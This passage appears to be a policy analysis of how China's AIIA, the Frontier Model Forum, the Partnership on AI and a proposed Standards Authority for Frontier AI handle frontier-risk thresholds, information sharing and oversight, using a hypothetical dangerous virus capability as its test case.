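These tests are the strongest evidence that AIIA's main partner can systematically examine a capability that could do large-scale damage. The results reflect badly on three of the alliance's leading signatories. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports. A company buying a coding model therefore can't easily tell whether it is one of the two high-risk ones, and the developer faces less public pressure to fix it.

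CAICT revised the benchmark in 2025, adding a frontier category alongside content, protection, applications and scenarios. That year it also published a longer report on AI safety, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term. According to Concordia AI, the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which is surprising given the warning from CAICT's president four months earlier.

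The 2026 tests cover agents, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models, among other things. CAICT scheduled them for June and July, with certificates to follow. Companies register voluntarily, so a developer can keep a troubling model out of the tests.

### FMF's papers and the AI Safety Fund

FMF's papers are much narrower. By the end of July 2026, the forum had published 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single question) and five longer technical reports. Six of the briefs date from 2026, and their subjects include security for AI agents, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and combining agents with biological design tools.

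*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from May 2025, shows how this work differs from AIIA's. It describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biology, the point at which a model's abilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. It also gives initial guidance on what evidence developers should use to decide whether a model has reached that point. Internal and outside biosafety experts, who met every two months, helped inform the brief.

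Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives unusually good advice on handling viruses. Under AIIA's commitments, it has tested the model and may disclose some general information about its methods. FMF's brief covers the next step, deciding whether the result is serious enough to require more protection before release. A companion brief from March 2025 sorts information from biological safety tests into what is for the public, what is for trusted experts only, and what a company should keep private, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker.

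These papers do not appear to bind members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). FMF calls the reporting tiers "preliminary thinking", and its list of publications contains no code of conduct. The annual report mentions one document that the members signed, a March 2025 agreement on sharing information. FMF's entry criteria require published safety guidelines but not the threshold in the biosafety brief, so a member could choose a much laxer threshold without breaking an FMF rule. All six members have separately promised to set thresholds by signing the Seoul Commitments, and FMF's papers help them decide where to set them.

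FMF also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that began in late 2023. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, paid for it. In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects including cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content. FMF took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, which had managed it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. FMF plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

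The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions combine text with original photographs and microscope images, and test whether a model can help a researcher troubleshoot a virus experiment. This ability is a better sign of danger than textbook knowledge, because much of the difficulty of laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test.

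Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and, as of December 2025, was waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The fund's $12 million is a small sum for companies of this size, but a good test can be useful to every developer, including those outside FMF. Each developer still has to decide for itself what score is too high.

### PAI's guidance

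PAI's main contribution on advanced models is its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, which it released for public comment in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) A developer selects the type of model and planned release, and receives a matching set of recommended practices. For frontier models, PAI advised developers to start with staged releases and restricted access before considering an open release. This is more specific than AIIA's position on open source, and it would be a demanding standard for companies such as DeepSeek, or for Meta in its more open period. But the advice depends mainly on the type of model and release, and sets no measured level of danger at which a developer must stop.

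PAI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, recommends that developers monitor agents while they work, so that a person or an automated system can step in before a mistake does harm. The amount of monitoring should depend on the stakes, whether the action can be reversed and what the agent can do. An agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that can transfer money. The advice is useful for companies that deploy agents, including the many PAI partners that do not build models, though most of the failures monitoring would catch are far less severe than those FMF works on.

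PAI does not appear to keep a public list of developers that have adopted either document. It has done better on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that people generate or alter with AI. Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok were among the first supporters of its 2023 framework on the subject, and supporters have published case studies of how they applied it. PAI's mixed membership helped there, since broadcasters, software companies and AI developers all have an interest in knowing which images are genuine, but few of those partners have anything to contribute on when a developer should withhold a frontier model.

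## How each body handles coordination on frontier risks

Rival developers need four things from a body that is meant to help them with severe risks:

- **Confidential exchange.** A developer can warn its competitors without also informing attackers or giving away trade secrets.
- **Agreed thresholds or standards.** Developers have settled in advance how much danger is too much.
- **Checks on compliance.** Someone outside a company can find out whether it has kept its promises.
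- **Contact between US and Chinese developers.** A warning can cross the border.

Suppose a developer discovers, shortly before releasing a model, that it can guide a person with little training through growing a dangerous virus. The developer's competitors need to know quickly, because their next models may well have the same ability.

### FMF's information-sharing agreement

An FMF member could tell the other five about the virus finding under an agreement that all six signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members may share what they know about the people responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities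 that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, so the agreement clearly covers the virus finding.

Competitors who discuss unreleased products risk breaking antitrust law, and a detailed test result can reveal how a company built its model. FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It also restricts how recipients may use the information, and an FMF brief from May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. For example, a member that receives a warning about a biological risk could use it to test its own model, strengthen its safeguards or prepare for an incident, but not to make its model better at biology.

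The other members would probably not have to do anything. The agreement is voluntary, and FMF's descriptions of it mention no duty to report a dangerous capability or act on a warning. FMF does not appear to have published the agreement, which may contain duties the descriptions leave out. But a duty to hold back a model is unlikely, partly because agreeing with competitors to delay products would raise much harder antitrust questions than sharing jailbreaks with them.

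In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. FMF had also used the agreement to develop resources on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These resources include datasets for evaluating models and documents on how models should respond.

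Outsiders cannot verify much of this. FMF has not said how many warnings members exchanged, who sent them, or whether anyone reported a dangerous capability before releasing a model. In May it wrote that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no example. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since describing a working jailbreak helps people who want to use it. A yearly count of warnings in each category would carry little of that risk and would show whether members share their most worrying findings or mainly swap jailbreaks.

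FMF is weaker on thresholds and compliance. Its biosafety brief would help the developer judge how serious the virus finding was, but each member sets its own limit. FMF does not appear to check whether members respect those limits or the restrictions on shared information. Companies outside FMF would not receive the warning. In February FMF planned a trial of information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

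### AIIA's lack of a shared channel

A Chinese developer that made the same discovery would have no comparable agreement to use. In its January 2026 report on safety governance, CAICT writes that information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defences is scattered among companies, with no platform for sharing it. Most companies that run into a problem therefore struggle to learn how others handled similar ones. The industry also lacks a common process for finding, reporting, assessing and repairing risks, and CAICT says some risks keep spreading because companies assess them too late or fix them incompletely.

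The institute that runs AIIA made this frank admission more than eight years after the alliance began. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for supporting the report, so the diagnosis probably reflects what large developers experience. CAICT also says that in big companies, AI safety usually belongs to one business department that struggles to coordinate with research, IT and legal teams. A warning about the virus might not easily reach the people who decide on the release, let alone another company.

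CAICT has started to fill part of the gap by building a database of AI vulnerabilities, with rules for how security companies and independent hackers report flaws and how CAICT assesses them. The database would suit a jailbreak, since a developer can patch the flaw and other developers can check their own models for it. It is a poor fit for the virus finding, because a model that gives expert advice on virology is working as designed and there may be no single flaw to repair.

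The developer could still informally tell CAICT, a state institute under the industry ministry. The government could then put pressure on every Chinese developer, including those outside AIIA, whereas FMF has no power over companies that haven't joined. But a company may keep quiet if it expects a report to bring an investigation or a delay. AIIA's pledge doesn't cover warning competitors or what a company should do after receiving a warning.

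The same CAICT report cites FMF as an example of industry cooperation, describing members as working out how to disclose vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities and sharing cases from red-teaming. Its source is a Microsoft post from October 2023, and the report does not mention the March 2025 agreement. CAICT evidently sees the value of a channel for sharing such information, but AIIA does not appear to have opened one since January. Its meetings on agent safety in June and July may have given companies a chance to share information.

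China's most detailed work on thresholds has also come from outside the alliance. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, the tests brought Chinese practice closer to that of Britain and the United States, and the laboratory used the British institute's evaluation software. A developer could use the framework to assess the virus finding, but AIIA's pledge does not require this.

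CAICT adds that test results from different Chinese organisations are hard to compare because the organisations have not agreed on methods, datasets or measures. Two developers could test for the same biological ability and be unable to interpret each other's results. CAICT points to a pilot in Singapore as one way forward. Companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework, and the organisers published the lessons. A similar pilot at AIIA would make compliance much easier to check.

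### PAI's influence on developers

PAI would be of little use in the first days after the discovery. The developer could raise the matter with PAI's staff or other partners, but PAI does not appear to have an agreement like FMF's that protects such a conversation, and most of its partners could do nothing about the model. Five of FMF's six members also belong to PAI, and they would have good reason to use FMF's channel instead, since they built it for this purpose.

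PAI could have more influence earlier, when companies write their release policies. Its guidance already recommends staged releases for frontier models, and a company's policy staff may find it easier to argue for caution if charities, academics and competitors have all endorsed the same practice. This influence is real but hard to trace. PAI's case studies on synthetic media show companies applying its advice to labels and disclosure, which required fairly little of them. No developer is known to have delayed or withheld a frontier model because of a discussion at PAI, which fits Access Now's complaint when it left.

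### Contact between US and Chinese developers

FMF's best-known dealings with Chinese developers have been hostile. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the companies were looking for Chinese competitors that did this in breach of the companies' terms of service.

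The dispute had become public in February, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a memo on 23 April, the White House science office called for companies and government to share more information on the practice. A State Department cable to American diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

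*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese reply from Fudan University, argues that distillation is an ordinary technique, that American researchers have also trained models on competitors' outputs, and that policing distillation was never part of FMF's public agenda. It also accuses the US of double standards, because the American coding company Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

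The Cursor example is weak because Moonshot had released Kimi openly, while Anthropic complained about fake accounts. The point about FMF's agenda is stronger but not fully convincing. FMF's founding statement did not mention distillation, but the 2025 agreement covers unauthorised access to models, which could reasonably include large-scale use of fraudulent accounts. It is unclear whether the three companies shared the information under that agreement.

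Distillation is partly a safety problem, because a copy may acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem for companies that spend billions of dollars on training. The episode makes FMF a poor place for American and Chinese developers to discuss biological risks. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which both signed AIIA's safety pledge, now have reason to see FMF as a group that collects evidence against them. American developers would hesitate to send details of a dangerous capability to companies they accuse of copying their models.

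CnAISDA is China's main channel for international talks on frontier safety. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a group of well-connected experts created it and launched it alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public advocate, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao gives it scientific standing. A document from the launch calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks.

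CnAISDA has the role instead of AIIA because foreign safety institutes wanted a counterpart to discuss catastrophic risk with, and a large alliance devoted mainly to industrial development was a poor match. CnAISDA also allowed the government to include several competing institutions without choosing among them. AIIA is still connected to CnAISDA through CAICT, which is a member. Wei Kai, who presented AIIA's annual report in February 2026, appears among the leaders on CnAISDA's website.

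CnAISDA has few resources for this work. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its address and telephone number were both at Tsinghua University. AI Frontiers described the same shortages in October 2025. By contrast, Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. American restrictions also make coordination harder. In March 2025, the US government put one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Conversation is still allowed, but the limits on technical discussion are unclear enough to discourage people.

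A bigger limitation is that CnAISDA's founding members do not include the commercial developers. To warn Anthropic or OpenAI about the virus by this route, a Chinese company would have to tell CAICT, CAICT would have to involve CnAISDA, and CnAISDA would have to find a foreign institute willing to pass the message on. No published procedure covers any of these steps.

AIIA does not appear to have had direct contact with FMF or PAI, and Baidu, the only known member of both AIIA and PAI, has left PAI. Concordia AI provides an indirect link through its work with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member of CnAISDA, but it would be hard to pass along a confidential warning about a specific model that way.

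### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of FMF's four founders have been planning another body to set standards, which suggests that they do not expect FMF to do so. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted industry to provide most of its funding so that it could hire leading experts and afford the computing power for large-scale tests.

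His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from federal law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

For a few weeks the US government seemed likely to take part. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported on 20 July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the administration and the companies could soon agree on one. But a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration, and plans for a federal role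 stalled.

The companies carried on without it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in September, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, also in The Information, reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

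In the virus example, a member of the Authority would have to test for the ability by a common method. An independent auditor could examine the result, and the member might have to report what it found. But the plan does not yet specify what would happen if the company released the model anyway. FINRA can put a broker out of business, while a voluntary authority could perhaps withdraw a certificate or expel a member, and neither penalty would affect a company that had never joined.

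Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have answered him directly.

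The charge is somewhat persuasive, because the largest developers would design the tests, and tests that cost Google very little could seriously burden a smaller competitor. The charge would be much weaker if the Authority gave smaller developers a vote, set its tests according to a model's abilities and let independent experts decide disputed cases. The companies have not said whether the Authority will do any of this.

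Other critics worry more about the lack of a government role. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, Steele (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, sees more danger in a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits. The plan removes the part of the FINRA model that makes companies obey, though, and while a politically controlled regulator could be a bad judge of safety, keeping the Authority out of White House control does not free it from the influence of the companies that pay for it.

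The government has since chosen a voluntary approach of its own. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment with the White House. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's progress, but the White House announced no means of enforcement. The Authority could supply standards for those audits. xAI has stayed out of FMF, so its signature suggests that American developers beyond FMF's members might accept some outside checks.

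The plan does not mean that FMF has failed at its own task. Companies share embarrassing information more readily with a body that cannot punish them, so FMF might receive fewer warnings if it also audited its members. There is a good case for keeping information sharing and auditing separate, but doing so leaves FMF able to spread the news about a dangerous model and unable to stop its release. The proposed Authority may have the same weakness.
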